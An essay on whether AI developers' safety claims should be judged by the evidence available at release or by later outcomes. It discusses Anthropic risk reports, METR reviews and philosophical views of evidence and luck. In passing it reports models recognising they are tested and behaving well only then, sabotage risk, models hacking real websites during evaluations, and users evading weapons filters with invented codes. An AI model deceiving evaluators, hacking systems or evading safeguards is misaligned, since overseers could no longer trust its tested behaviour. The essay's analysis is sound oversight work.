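# Judging AI safety claims by the evidence at release or by later outcomes

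## What a safety claim is and what an evaluation of it can judge

A safety claim is a stated conclusion about how much risk an AI model poses, or about how well a safeguard works. Companies that build the most capable models publish such claims around the time they put a model into use, often in only a few words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) rates the risk of a model sabotaging an organisation that relies on it as "very low but not negligible", and the risk of a model helping someone make a novel chemical or biological weapon as "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) rates cybersecurity and biological threats "Low" and persuasion "Medium".

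Months after a model's release, users have held millions of conversations with it, researchers have probed it, and something may have gone wrong. Someone who then asks whether the developer's original safety claim was a good one can draw on two bodies of evidence. The release evidence is whatever was available when the developer made the claim and released the model. The outcome evidence is what people learn afterwards, including whether incidents occurred, measured rates of misbehaviour, and the results of later tests. People disagree about which of the two should settle the verdict, partly because they are judging different things.

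"Release" here means the moment a model goes into use, inside the company or outside it. Anthropic deployed Claude Opus 4.6 to its own staff before offering it to the public, so the model had two releases, and the company could know more at the second than at the first.

### From tests to a published claim

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluations as systematic assessments of a model's performance, capabilities, vulnerabilities or likely impacts. Testers give the model tasks, try to get harmful answers out of it, and stage situations in which it could misbehave. Some testers are from outside the company. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) reports that Anthropic gave early versions of a model to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and to Apollo Research, a testing organisation.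 Both looked for signs of misalignment, such as deception or attempts at self-preservation. They could publish their findings independently, but only after Anthropic had reviewed and possibly redacted them.

Such tests are better at finding a dangerous ability than at ruling one out. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) describes a benchmark on which OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error in software. Other researchers then gave the same model better supporting software, and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and all of them when allowed several. A developer who had taken the first result as proof that the model lacked the ability would have been wrong, even though the test was honest. Another problem is evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being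 tested. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) describes evaluators trying to work out how a model that knows it is being tested would behave in ordinary use.

The developer reports its tests and safeguards in a system card, a document it publishes with the model. The California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12* now requires a large developer to publish summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments and their results by the day it deploys a new frontier model. The developer can publish these summaries in the system card.

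A risk report is a periodic document in which a developer argues that its models together pose a given level of risk. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), Anthropic publishes one every three to six months. Each report covers every publicly deployed model and some internal ones, and considers the models' capabilities together with their safeguards. The format grew out of a pilot that Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) released with two reviews, one internal and one by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models.

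Both kinds of document may be based on a safety case, a term that AI developers took from older safety-critical industries. Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) define it in *Safety Cases* as a structured rationale that a system is unlikely to cause significant harm in a particular setting. A safety case has to explain how the evidence supports the conclusion, whereas a system card can list test results and leave readers to make the connection. The sabotage section of Anthropic's February report is structured roughly like a safety case. Anthropic argues that there was little reason to expect dangerous goals in the model, that an alignment assessment found none, that the model could not have undermined that assessment, and that its capacity for hidden reasoning and long independent work is limited. The rating of "very low but not negligible" rests on those four sub-claims and on the company's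 monitoring and security. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) lists other evidence that a safety case can use alongside tests, including expert judgement, comparisons with other systems and explanations of a model's inner workings.

Sometimes outsiders review the argument as well as the model. Anthropic asks its reviewers whether a risk report contains enough information, how strong its reasoning is, and where they disagree with it. Its policy requires this review only when a report covers highly capable models and omits information readers need to judge its conclusion. The company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which has a role in its governance, may request a review at other times. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested one for the August 2026 report. Even when an auditor is invited, the public must take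 some things on trust. Tang (2026) points out in *Safety Cases We Can Check Together* that no outsider can confirm that the system tested is the one people are using, or that the published transcript is complete.

After release, developers and others monitor how the model behaves, gather reports from users and fix the problems they find. Clymer and colleagues want auditors to keep checking whether a safety case still holds, and to withdraw approval if new evidence undermines it. Developers also revise their claims. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

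### Four objects of judgement

Suppose a developer's testers hold 500 conversations with a new chatbot before its release, and reviewers find no harmful answers. The developer writes in the system card that harmful answers occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, and releases the chatbot to the public. An evaluator who later asks whether this was a good claim may be asking any of four questions.

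The simplest thing an evaluation can judge is whether the claim is true. If a developer claims that fewer than 1 in 10,000 of a chatbot's conversations contain a harmful answer, that is either true or false, although reviewers can only estimate the fraction because they read a sample and make mistakes. Claims about rare disasters are harder to judge. Clymer and colleagues give, as an example of an acceptable limit, a 0.1% probability that a system causes a catastrophe during its period of use. If a developer claims to have met that limit and a catastrophe happens, the claim may still have been correct, because events with a probability of 0.1% do sometimes occur. The absence of a catastrophe wouldn't show that the claim was correct either, since a system with a 5% chance of causing one would still cause none 95% of the time.

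A claim is supported if the release evidence makes it as probable as the developer says it is, whether or not it proves true. METR (2026), for example, agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but found the evidence in the February report inadequate to establish it. California law allows for the opposite case, in which a developer makes a reasonable claim that is wrong. It prohibits developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but exempts statements made in good faith that were "reasonable under the circumstances".

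An evaluator may instead be judging the decision to release, which depends on things outside the claim, such as how bad the harm would be, what good the model does, and what would be lost by waiting. If the chatbot handles ten million conversations a day, a rate just under the claimed limit still means nearly 1,000 harmful answers daily. That may be tolerable if the answers are merely rude, but not if they explain how to make a poison. A developer with little evidence for a safety claim might still reasonably release a model to 200 volunteers. Anthropic explicitly separates the two judgments by rating each risk and then asking whether its continued development passes a cost-benefit test for society.

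Two standards for judging such decisions are already in use. *California SB 53* (2025), which created the state's disclosure rules, calls for due care proportional to "the scale of the foreseeable risks", which suggests judging developers by what they could have known beforehand. Under Anthropic's policy, the company looks back at certain internal deployments and discusses whether they seem reasonable "in light of any noteworthy new information", which allows it to consider what it learned later.

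The last question is whether to trust the developer's future claims. The answer depends more on the developer's habits than on any single claim, so an evaluator learns little from one lucky or unlucky result. The evaluator learns more from how the developer reached its conclusion and what it did when it discovered a mistake.

A disclosure from August 2026 shows how the four questions can have different answers. Anthropic runs classifiers, programs meant to block a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reported that from May 2025 to April 2026 these had not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people had access. The February 2026 risk report, which rated the risk from known kinds of chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible",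 fell inside that period. The risk may still have been that low. Whether the February evidence supported the rating depends on what the company knew, or should have checked, about where its classifiers were running. Giving contractors access may or may not have been sound, depending on how well they were vetted and what other safeguards against misuse were in place. An evaluator deciding how much to trust Anthropic has to weigh the eleven-month gap against the company's decision to publish the figures itself.

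### Probability given the evidence

The notation P(claim | evidence) helps distinguish whether a claim is true from how well the evidence supports it. It means the probability that the claim is true, given the evidence. The vertical bar means "given", and the evaluator may take into account only what is to its right. For the chatbot, P(claim | release evidence) is the probability that harmful answers occur in fewer than 1 in 10,000 conversations, for someone who knows about the 500 clean tests and anything else available at release, but nothing that came later.

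Now take a different claim, with invented numbers. A developer says it is 95% sure that a safeguard works. The release evidence makes this only 60% probable. A year of monitoring goes well, and the probability rises to 97%. In the notation:

- P(claim | release evidence) = 0.60
- P(claim | release evidence and outcome evidence) = 0.97

The good year is later corroboration, meaning outcome evidence that makes an earlier claim more probable. It gives everyone reason to believe in the safeguard now, but the first figure stays at 0.60 and the claim as the developer made it remains unsupported.

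Developers seldom attach a probability to their conclusions, so an evaluator must decide how much confidence a phrase like "very low" conveys. The chatbot's system card gives 1 in 10,000 as the claimed rate of harmful answers, but doesn't state how confident the developer is in that rate. Two careful evaluators may also have different background knowledge. Given the same 500 conversations, someone who knows that the developer's last three chatbots behaved well will find the claim more probable than someone who has never heard of the company. Evaluators therefore need to agree on whether such knowledge counts as part of the release evidence. Anthropic counts it, citing experience with earlier models among its grounds for the sabotage rating.

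### Where support and truth disagree

A safety claim can be supported or unsupported, and true or false, which gives four combinations. The table illustrates them with one invented claim, a developer's statement that its filter blocks at least 95% of requests for help with weapons.

| | The claim turned out true | The claim turned out false |
|---|---|---|
| **Supported at release** | The developer tried 20,000 varied requests, many of them written by outside experts, and the filter blocked 99%. In use it blocks 98%. | The developer ran the same 20,000 tests with the same result. After release, users discover that requests in an invented code get through. The trick spreads, and the filter now blocks 70%. |
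| **Unsupported at release** | The developer tried ten requests, all written by the engineers who built the filter. In use it blocks 98%. | The developer tried the same ten requests. In use the filter blocks 60%. |

By almost any standard, the developer with 20,000 tests and a working filter made a good claim, and the developer with ten tests and a leaky filter made a bad one. The dispute is mostly about the other two cells.

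Where the claim was supported but false, the developer did careful work but the public still got a filter that fails. One evaluator calls this bad luck. Another replies that any competent tester would have tried an invented code, so the claim was never supported and belongs in the row below. The second evaluator may be right, but this conclusion is easier to reach after learning about the trick, because people who know an outcome tend to overrate how foreseeable it was (hindsight bias).

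If the claim was unsupported but true, the developer guessed correctly and the public got what it was promised. Praising the claim would suggest to the next company that testing a filter on ten requests is enough, but faulting it would mean condemning a correct statement that nobody had cause to regret. An evaluator may not even be sure that the claim was true, since a year without reported failures can mean that the filter works or that nobody noticed when it failed.

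There are four positions on how to judge these cases. The first is that only the evidence at release counts, so the careful developer made a good claim and the guesser a bad one, whatever happened next. The second is that outcomes should decide, because the public has to live with the actual risk, however good the reasoning about it was. The third is that developers should register their claims before release as dated forecasts with a fixed scoring rule, and that we should judge the claims by their scores. The fourth is that a developer may release provisionally on incomplete evidence if it accepts a duty to produce the rest afterwards.

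## The view that only the evidence available at release counts

The English mathematician William Clifford's 1877 essay *The Ethics of Belief* makes the best-known argument for judging a belief only by the evidence behind it, however things turn out.

### The shipowner

Clifford imagines a shipowner who is about to send emigrants to sea. The ship is old, not especially well built, and has often needed repairs. Others have questioned whether it is seaworthy, and the owner wonders if he should pay for an overhaul. He talks himself out of it, telling himself that the ship has come through many voyages and storms and that Providence will surely look after the families on board. By the time the ship sails, he sincerely believes it is safe. It sinks in mid-ocean, and he collects the insurance.

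Clifford finds the owner guilty of the deaths. The owner's sincerity is no defence, because "he had no right to believe on such evidence as was before him". Clifford then supposes that the ship was sound and completed this voyage and many more. He argues that the owner would be just as guilty and would merely have escaped being found out.

The changed ending turns a story about carelessness into an argument against judging by outcomes. The owner knows the same facts, reasons the same way and gives the same order in both versions. Only the condition of the ship's timbers differs, and he never had them inspected. Excusing him when the ship arrives would give him credit for something he knew nothing about. A developer that tests a weapons filter on ten requests and announces that it blocks 95% of weapons requests is in much the same position, whether or not the filter works.

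The shipowner did have some evidence, since a ship that has survived many storms is more likely to survive another than an untested one. But he also had specific reasons for doubt and never looked into them. AI developers also argue from experience with earlier models. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report adds evidence about the new models, including how the company trained them and what an alignment assessment found.

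In Clifford's second story, people accuse members of a religious group of stealing children. A commission clears the accused and finds that the accusers could easily have obtained the evidence of innocence through a fair inquiry. Clifford again reverses the facts, supposing that a better investigation proves the accused guilty. The accusers would then say that they were right and that people should believe them next time. Clifford concedes that people might believe them, but denies that the accusers would be any more honourable. A developer would be doing the same if it asked the public to trust its next safety claim because its last one, which it never properly checked, happened to be true.

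Clifford partly accepts the objection that the shipowner's wrong lay in sending the ship, not in what he believed about her. Even an owner who felt certain should have had her examined before trusting lives to her. But Clifford adds that a man who is already convinced can't investigate as fairly as one who is still in doubt, so the belief itself does harm. He also accepts that people must sometimes act on probabilities too weak to justify belief. By the same reasoning, a developer could release a model to volunteers on weak evidence, provided that it didn't call the model safe.

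Clifford judges the owner's character as much as his belief, so his argument needs some care when applied to a published claim. In *The Cliffordian Virtue*, a modern defence of Clifford, Zamulinski (2013) argues that people deserve blame for not trying to avoid unsupported beliefs, but not for trying and failing. That rule is sensible for blaming people but would be too generous for grading claims. A small company might work hard for months, learn very little about its model, and then publish a confident statement that is unsupported even though its staff did their best.

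### Incentives and reliance

Another argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's guilt, concerns what developers will do next. Clifford thought the worst effect of believing without evidence was the habit it creates in the believer and in everyone who deals with him. Zamulinski compares excusing lucky beliefs to defending gambling by mentioning only the wins. Anyone who permits belief beyond the evidence because it is sometimes true also permits denial and delusion.

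When harm is rare, grading by outcome gives developers little incentive to test carefully. Suppose, for illustration, that a carelessly tested model has a 2% chance of causing serious harm in its first year, and that careful testing would cut that chance to 1% but cost $10 million. An evaluator who waits a year and then grades by outcome will approve of the careless developer 98% of the time and the careful one 99% of the time. The testing halves the risk but raises the developer's chance of approval by only one percentage point. An evaluator who looks at the release evidence can tell the two developers apart without waiting.

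A large enough penalty for harm could restore the incentive. Testing lowers the careful developer's chance of being penalised by one percentage point, so it pays for itself if the penalty exceeds $1 billion. But many companies couldn't pay that much, and a company that would go bankrupt at $200 million has no more reason to fear a fine of $1 billion than one of $200 million.

The other argument is about who uses a safety claim and when. The emigrants had to decide whether to board before the ship sailed. Similarly, a hospital choosing a chatbot in the week of its release can rely only on what people know that week. A safety claim helps the hospital if it conveys how much confidence the evidence justifies. A verdict a year later, which depends on what happened in between, comes too late to help with that choice.

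This second argument doesn't extend to decisions about current use. A hospital deciding today whether to keep using the chatbot should consider everything it has learned since, including a year of incidents. Defenders of the release-evidence view can agree, because they regard this as a new judgement about a different claim, "the model is safe to use now", which is judged by the evidence available now.

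### What counts as available

The main difficulty for this view is defining which evidence was available. "Available" could mean the evidence that the developer held, the evidence it could have gathered with little effort, or anything that somebody in the field knew. One example is the developer whose weapons filter passed 20,000 tests and then failed against requests in an invented code. Two such requests may have got through in testing and been recorded in a log that nobody read. Or the logs may have contained nothing, but one engineer could have exposed the weakness in a day. Or a student may have described the trick in an obscure thesis. The developer's safety claim might be supported on one meaning of "available" and unsupported on another.

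In *Having Evidence* (1988), the philosopher Richard Feldman argues that a person's evidence at any moment is only what he is thinking of at that moment. Feldman and Earl Conee had already argued in *Evidentialism* (1985) that a belief is justified if it fits the evidence the believer has. They discuss Hilary Kornblith's example of a headstrong young physicist who so dislikes criticism that he doesn't listen when a senior colleague raises a devastating objection. The physicist has plainly behaved badly, but Feldman and Conee separate the question of whether he gathered evidence well from the question of whether his belief fits the evidence he ended up with.

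A company doesn't have thoughts in the way a physicist does, so applying Feldman's test takes some interpretation. The nearest equivalent may be whatever the people who wrote and approved the claim had considered. A looser equivalent would be everything in the company's files and systems. The gap in Anthropic's bioweapon classifiers shows how much the two can differ. The Next Web reports that a setting meant only for internal use had switched off both blocking and logging on the company's human feedback platforms. The setting was in Anthropic's systems the whole time, but the February 2026 report had not considered those platforms as a source of risk, as Anthropic later acknowledged. Anthropic has since revised its rating of the February risk from "very low" to "low".

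If only the evidence the authors had considered counts, the gap was not part of the release evidence, and the original rating can't be criticized on that ground. Many people will find this too lenient, and it also creates a bad incentive. A developer could protect its claims by skipping tests, since a test it never ran couldn't count against them. Feldman can reply that the failure to look is a separate fault, which an evaluator is free to condemn. The evaluator would then conclude both that the rating fitted what its authors knew and that they ought to have known more.

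In *Should Have Known* (2017), Sanford Goldberg argues that evidence a person lacks can undermine their belief if other people were entitled to expect them to have that evidence. The entitlement often comes from the person's role. Patients, for example, expect their doctor to keep up with medical research. If a doctor hasn't, and prescribes a drug that recent trials found to be dangerous, her belief that the drug is safe is unjustified even though it fits everything she has read.

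Goldberg's account suits published safety claims better than Feldman's. A developer that announces "our filter works" invites strangers to rely on it, and they will reasonably assume that somebody has checked where the filter is switched on. One test request sent through a contractor platform would probably have shown that Anthropic's classifiers were off. On Goldberg's account, the company should therefore have known about the gap in February, although nobody there discovered it until April. Clifford's wording is consistent with this, since he judges the shipowner by the evidence "before him" but faults the accusers for not gathering evidence that they "might easily have obtained".

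The gap also complicates the division between release evidence and outcome evidence. Anthropic learned of it after making the claim, as it would with outcome evidence, but the gap already existed in February and Anthropic could have discovered it then. Evaluators who judge by the evidence available at release therefore have to ask when evidence became obtainable as well as when someone obtained it.

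An even stricter standard would count everything known anywhere in the field, so a developer could not plead ignorance of published work. That seems fair for an attack that every specialist has read about, but less fair for the student's thesis, because a developer would have to read everything written about AI in every language before it could safely claim anything.

### Where the law draws the line

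Courts have long dealt with this problem, because they often have to decide what a defendant should have known. Negligence law in England and the United States requires people to take reasonable care against foreseeable risks. A defendant's ignorance of a risk doesn't excuse him if a reasonable person in his position would have known of it.

The American judge Learned Hand gave a formula for reasonable care in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour with nobody aboard. The owner should take a precaution if

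B < P × L

where B is the burden of taking it, P is the probability of the accident and L is the size of the loss. Hand was writing about precautions in general, but the formula can be adapted to decide whether a test was cheap enough for its result to count as available. Suppose that a test costs $200,000 and has a 2% chance of exposing a flaw that would otherwise cause $50 million of harm. P × L is then $1 million, five times the cost, and a developer that skipped the test should answer for what it would have found. If the chance of finding the flaw were only 0.1%, P × L would be $50,000 and skipping the test would be reasonable. The evaluator must use the probability as it looked beforehand, which is hard to do once everyone knows about the flaw.

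Following common practice does not always protect a company from liability. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Learned Hand's court held the owners of two tugs liable for coal barges lost in a gale. Neither tug had a working radio receiver, so the crews missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but the court reasoned that an adequate set was cheap and that a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution. AI developers who test their models no more thoroughly than their competitors might also be held liable.

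In the English case *Roe v Minister of Health* (1954), the Court of Appeal judged a hospital by what was known at the time of the accident. Two patients were paralysed in 1947 after the hospital gave them spinal anaesthetic from glass ampoules. It had stored the ampoules in disinfectant, which had seeped in through invisible cracks. Medical writers did not draw attention to the danger until 1951, so the court found no negligence. Lord Denning warned against looking at "the 1947 accident with 1954 spectacles". By 1954, a hospital that stored its ampoules the same way would have been negligent.

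European product law comes closest to counting everything known in the field. Directive (EU) 2024/2853 on defective products applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether it runs on the customer's device or remotely. Free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity is exempt. A manufacturer is liable for certain kinds of harm from a defective product, including death, injury and damage to property, even if it took all reasonable care.

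A manufacturer can escape liability through the development-risk defence, unless the member state concerned has excluded it. It has to prove that "the objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" at the relevant time "was not such that the defectiveness could be discovered". The manufacturer's own knowledge and its competitors' usual practice are irrelevant. But in *Commission v United Kingdom* (1997), which concerned the similar defence in the previous directive, the EU's Court of Justice held that the knowledge must have been accessible. The court's Advocate General had contrasted an American study in an international English-language journal with research that an academic in Manchuria published in Chinese in a local journal. Nobody could fairly expect a European manufacturer to have found the Manchurian paper, and the student's obscure thesis might get similar treatment.

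An English court read the defence narrowly in *A v National Blood Authority* (2001), a case brought by patients who had caught hepatitis C from transfusions before a screening test was in use. Doctors knew that some blood carried the infection but could not tell which bags. The judge rejected the defence because the risk itself was known. If courts treat AI similarly, a developer who knows that users can often get past models' safeguards may not be able to rely on the defence by arguing that it couldn't have discovered the particular method used.

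The new directive also extends the relevant time beyond the moment of release to include "the period in which the product was within the manufacturer's control", which includes any time when the manufacturer can supply updates. A company that runs its model on its own servers can usually update it for as long as anyone uses it, so the company may be liable for flaws that became discoverable only after release.

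None of these rules was written to grade safety claims, though advertising law comes closer because it can require a company to have evidence for a claim before making it. But the cases suggest a workable meaning of "available" for evaluators. It includes what the developer knew, what it could have learned with effort and expense proportionate to the risk, and what a competent specialist could have found in accessible published work.

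### A threshold that Anthropic may have crossed

METR tried to apply such a standard to a real claim in its November 2026 review of an Anthropic risk report. The report, published on 14 August 2026, covers models up to 15 July, including Model 2, which Anthropic had released only to its own staff. One section covers the risk from automated research, which is that AI systems do so much of the work of building their successors that progress becomes too fast to control. Anthropic rated the catastrophic risk from this as low and said publicly that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

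The factor of two matters because of a threshold in Anthropic's policy, which Cotra (2026) describes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. The threshold requires that Anthropic observe or expect its models' capabilities to be improving at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research. The speed-up must also be plausibly due to AI rather than to growth in computing power or other inputs. In passages that Mowshowitz quotes, Anthropic calls the doubling a "potential early warning". It most fears a compounding process equivalent to scaling up its efforts at least a thousandfold within a year.

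The public report gave readers some reason to think that this was still distant. One piece of evidence was CoBench, which tests whether a model can find the root cause of research problems that Anthropic's staff have already solved. Model 2 diagnosed 62.8% of them, up from 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic believes a model would need to score about 85% before it could fully replace the company's research staff.

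In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold at the time. These judgments are consistent because a company can double its pace of research and still be far from a thousandfold increase. METR had already found the February report's argument inadequate in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*.

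METR had also read a private version of the August report, which was less definite than the public one. Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that the private version put the central estimate of the speed-up just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low. But the private version also contained the sentence "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speed-up of 1.97. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

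Whether the public statement was a supported claim depends on how much confidence it conveyed. The private central estimate was just below two, and any error was believed to be probably on the high side. This made it more likely than not, but apparently far from certain, that the true speed-up was below two. The evidence therefore supported "not yet" in the sense of "probably not yet", but not as a settled fact, and a reader who took it as settled had no way of knowing about the doubt. The threshold also covers progress that Anthropic expects as well as progress it has observed, so a current speed-up just under two wouldn't be enough to stay below it.

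An evaluator who counts only the evidence available at release has to be careful with METR's other findings. On the same day, METR published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a separate study of how much AI was speeding up the company's work. Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times wouldn't have surprised them. Their main analysis used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. Scores on the index had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

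Those figures use data from after August, so to that extent they are outcome evidence and can't count against what Anthropic said in August. The 1.97 figure can count against it, because METR derived it from numbers that were already in the private report. METR also used the period from March 2024 to October 2025 as its baseline for recent progress, whereas the threshold refers to the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much. Brinsa notes that Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later increase look larger than it was.

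### Judging evidence behind redactions

METR could compare the public claim with the private evidence because Anthropic let it see both, but most people who want to judge the claim can't do that. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information from METR's publications, and METR reports that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was withholding confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks and forecasts.

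Cotra's article shows how much an informed reader can check without the unredacted assessment. She works at METR but had not seen it, and she concluded from the public figures and the policy's wording that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold. She could partly check the condition about speed against the published benchmark analysis. For the condition about cause, she had to rely on METR's judgement that AI was responsible for most of the current speed-up, because Anthropic had redacted the reasons for that judgement.

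Relying on someone else's judgement can be reasonable. Zamulinski counts trustworthy testimony as evidence or an adequate substitute for it. Outsiders must then judge how far to trust the witness, and some public information can help them. Bot Mutiny reports that METR's staff spent more than eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and accepted no payment, although they used free access to Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could affect its future access to companies, but it was free to disclose that Anthropic had redacted material and whether its conclusions depended on that material.

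A review without redactions may rest on much less evidence. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed a different part of the August report for METR. Anthropic could have vetoed this review, but it appeared without redactions. The reviewers describe their work as relatively lightweight. They had read only the company's internal risk report, and so had seen far less than the team that studied automated research.

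The August report gives little reason to assume that whatever a company withholds would have strengthened its case, or that it would have weakened it. Some of what Anthropic withheld apparently concerned methods that competitors could copy, but the private version also contained doubts about the factor of two that a public reader would have wanted to know. The Next Web reports that Anthropic had a Claude model review the report's misalignment section. The review criticised the company for redacting in full an incident that was among the most informative about the models' alignment, and argued that Anthropic could have published a more abstract account.

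Evaluators therefore have to specify whose evidence they mean. An outsider can fairly report that METR, having seen the private evidence, agreed that the risk was low, and that the public evidence doesn't settle whether the models had crossed the threshold. Ignoring redacted evidence would be unfair to a developer with good reasons for secrecy, but accepting it on the developer's word alone would let any company support any claim by calling the proof confidential. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, suggests that Congress should obtain the full assessment, which would let public officials examine the evidence without revealing it to Anthropic's competitors.

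### When a supported claim is false

Even when every document is open to inspection, a supported claim can be false, and people who rely on it can be harmed. If twenty developers each claim to be 95% sure that their safeguard works, and the evidence justifies that confidence, on average one of the safeguards will fail. It seems callous to tell the people harmed by that failure that the developer made a good claim. They may also feel that a developer whose model has hurt someone deserves more blame than one whose model hasn't, an intuition that philosophers discuss as moral luck.

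Defenders of the view can answer much of this by judging the claim separately from what the developer owes afterwards. Under the EU directive, a company may owe an injured person compensation even if it took every reasonable care. The developer must also keep its claims up to date. Once it learns that requests in an invented code get past the filter, it can no longer say that the filter blocks 95% of requests, however well the tests supported that figure at release.

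The reply doesn't cover mistakes that everyone shares. Suppose all developers overestimate how reliably their monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. Each will judge its evidence sufficient, outside reviewers with the same assumptions will agree, and the claims will be false much more often than anyone expects. Mowshowitz points to such a case at Anthropic. In one set of evaluations, its models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. The company found out only when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

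After such a discovery, a defender of the view would demand better monitoring to support the next claim but keep the verdict on the old one, unless the developer should have known better at the time. This is consistent, but it means that people who hold the view can't tell from release evidence alone how much evidence is enough. Developers and reviewers learn that partly by seeing which well-supported claims turn out to be false.

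## The view that outcomes should decide

If people learn how much evidence is enough by watching which claims fail, one might also judge each claim by whether it failed. Philosophers have defended versions of this view that are harder to dismiss than the simplest one, which seems to reward lucky guesses.

### Gauguin's gamble

The English philosopher Bernard Williams argued in *Moral Luck* (1976) that only the result can justify some choices. His example, loosely based on the painter Paul Gauguin, is a man who abandons his family and moves to Tahiti, hoping to become a great artist. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck*, he can't work out beforehand whether this is reasonable, because even if he has good grounds for thinking that he has talent, he can't know what will come of it or whether leaving will help. Williams concludes that "the only thing that will justify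 his choice will be success itself", and that only failure could show the choice to be unjustified.

Not every failure would do so. If an injury on the voyage had ended Gauguin's painting career, nobody would have learned whether he was right about his gifts. If he had painted for years and produced poor work, he would have been wrong about the gifts his choice depended on. Williams counts only the second kind of failure against the choice, and evaluators of safety claims need a similar distinction. Suppose a developer claims that its filter blocks requests for help with weapons. If a thief copies the model and runs it without the filter, the resulting harm is no evidence that the filter was weak. But if ordinary users get past the filter by rewording their requests, the claim has failed.

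Thomas Nagel's *Moral Luck*, a reply to Williams's paper of the same title, begins with Immanuel Kant's view that luck should make no difference to how we judge a person. Nagel points out that our actual judgements depend heavily on luck. A drunk driver who swerves onto an empty pavement is guilty of a traffic offence, but if people happen to be walking there, he is guilty of killing them. Luck also affects a person's character and the temptations he faces. Nagel thinks that if we subtract everything outside a person's control, almost nothing is left to judge. He doesn't resolve the conflict, but he rejects the idea that a person who decides sensibly on what he knows is safe from reproach, because "how things turn out determines what he has done".

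The usual reply to both philosophers is that luck affects how much harm someone does, and how much we know about him, but not how well he chose. Michael Zimmerman argues in *Taking Luck Seriously* (2002) that the driver who kills is to blame for more things than the lucky driver, but is not more blameworthy. Norvin Richards argues in *Luck and Desert* (1986) that we rarely see how carelessly someone behaved, so we treat the harm as a sign of carelessness. On this reply, Gauguin's gamble was already reasonable or unreasonable when he boarded the ship, and success only gave him a reason to be glad. Nagel had a related doubt about why Gauguin's own later satisfaction should count as a moral justification, as Williams held, if success doesn't allow him to justify himself to others. Rosell, in *Decisió, justificació i retrospectivitat*, sides with Williams, with some corrections, and argues that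 events after a choice can be relevant to its moral assessment.

The reply is more convincing for safety claims than for Gauguin. He could gamble on his talent without telling anyone that he would probably succeed. A developer that publishes the words "very low" has told other people how probable the harm is, and it either had the evidence for that statement or didn't. Williams's argument therefore applies better to the decision to release a model, which is a gamble when nobody has built anything like it. But if Richards is right, outcomes are still important for judging claims, because they are evidence of how carefully somebody worked.

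### Methods that usually give true answers

Reliabilism, a theory of knowledge, gives outcomes a larger role. Alvin Goldman's *What Is Justified Belief?* (1979) proposes that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that tends to produce true beliefs. Looking at a nearby object in good light is such a process, but wishful thinking isn't. The theory therefore counts the belief of Clifford's shipowner as unjustified even if his ship arrives, because people who talk themselves out of their doubts are often wrong.

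A reliabilist judges a claim by the method behind it, and so doesn't have to praise lucky guesses. But the quality of a method depends on how often its conclusions are true, and an evaluator can only find that out by comparing those conclusions with what happened. A team could follow a detailed protocol, document every step, satisfy its reviewers and still be wrong a third of the time.

The theory differs most sharply from the release-evidence view when a careful person is deceived. In *Justification, Truth, and Coherence*, Keith Lehrer and Stewart Cohen (1983) imagine someone who reasons as well as we do but whose experiences are caused by a demon, so that nearly everything he believes about the world is false. Most people feel that his beliefs are still justified, which is a problem for Goldman's theory. Testers are in a milder version of the same position when a model behaves well only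 during tests. An evaluator could reasonably excuse the testers and still refuse to rely on their method again.

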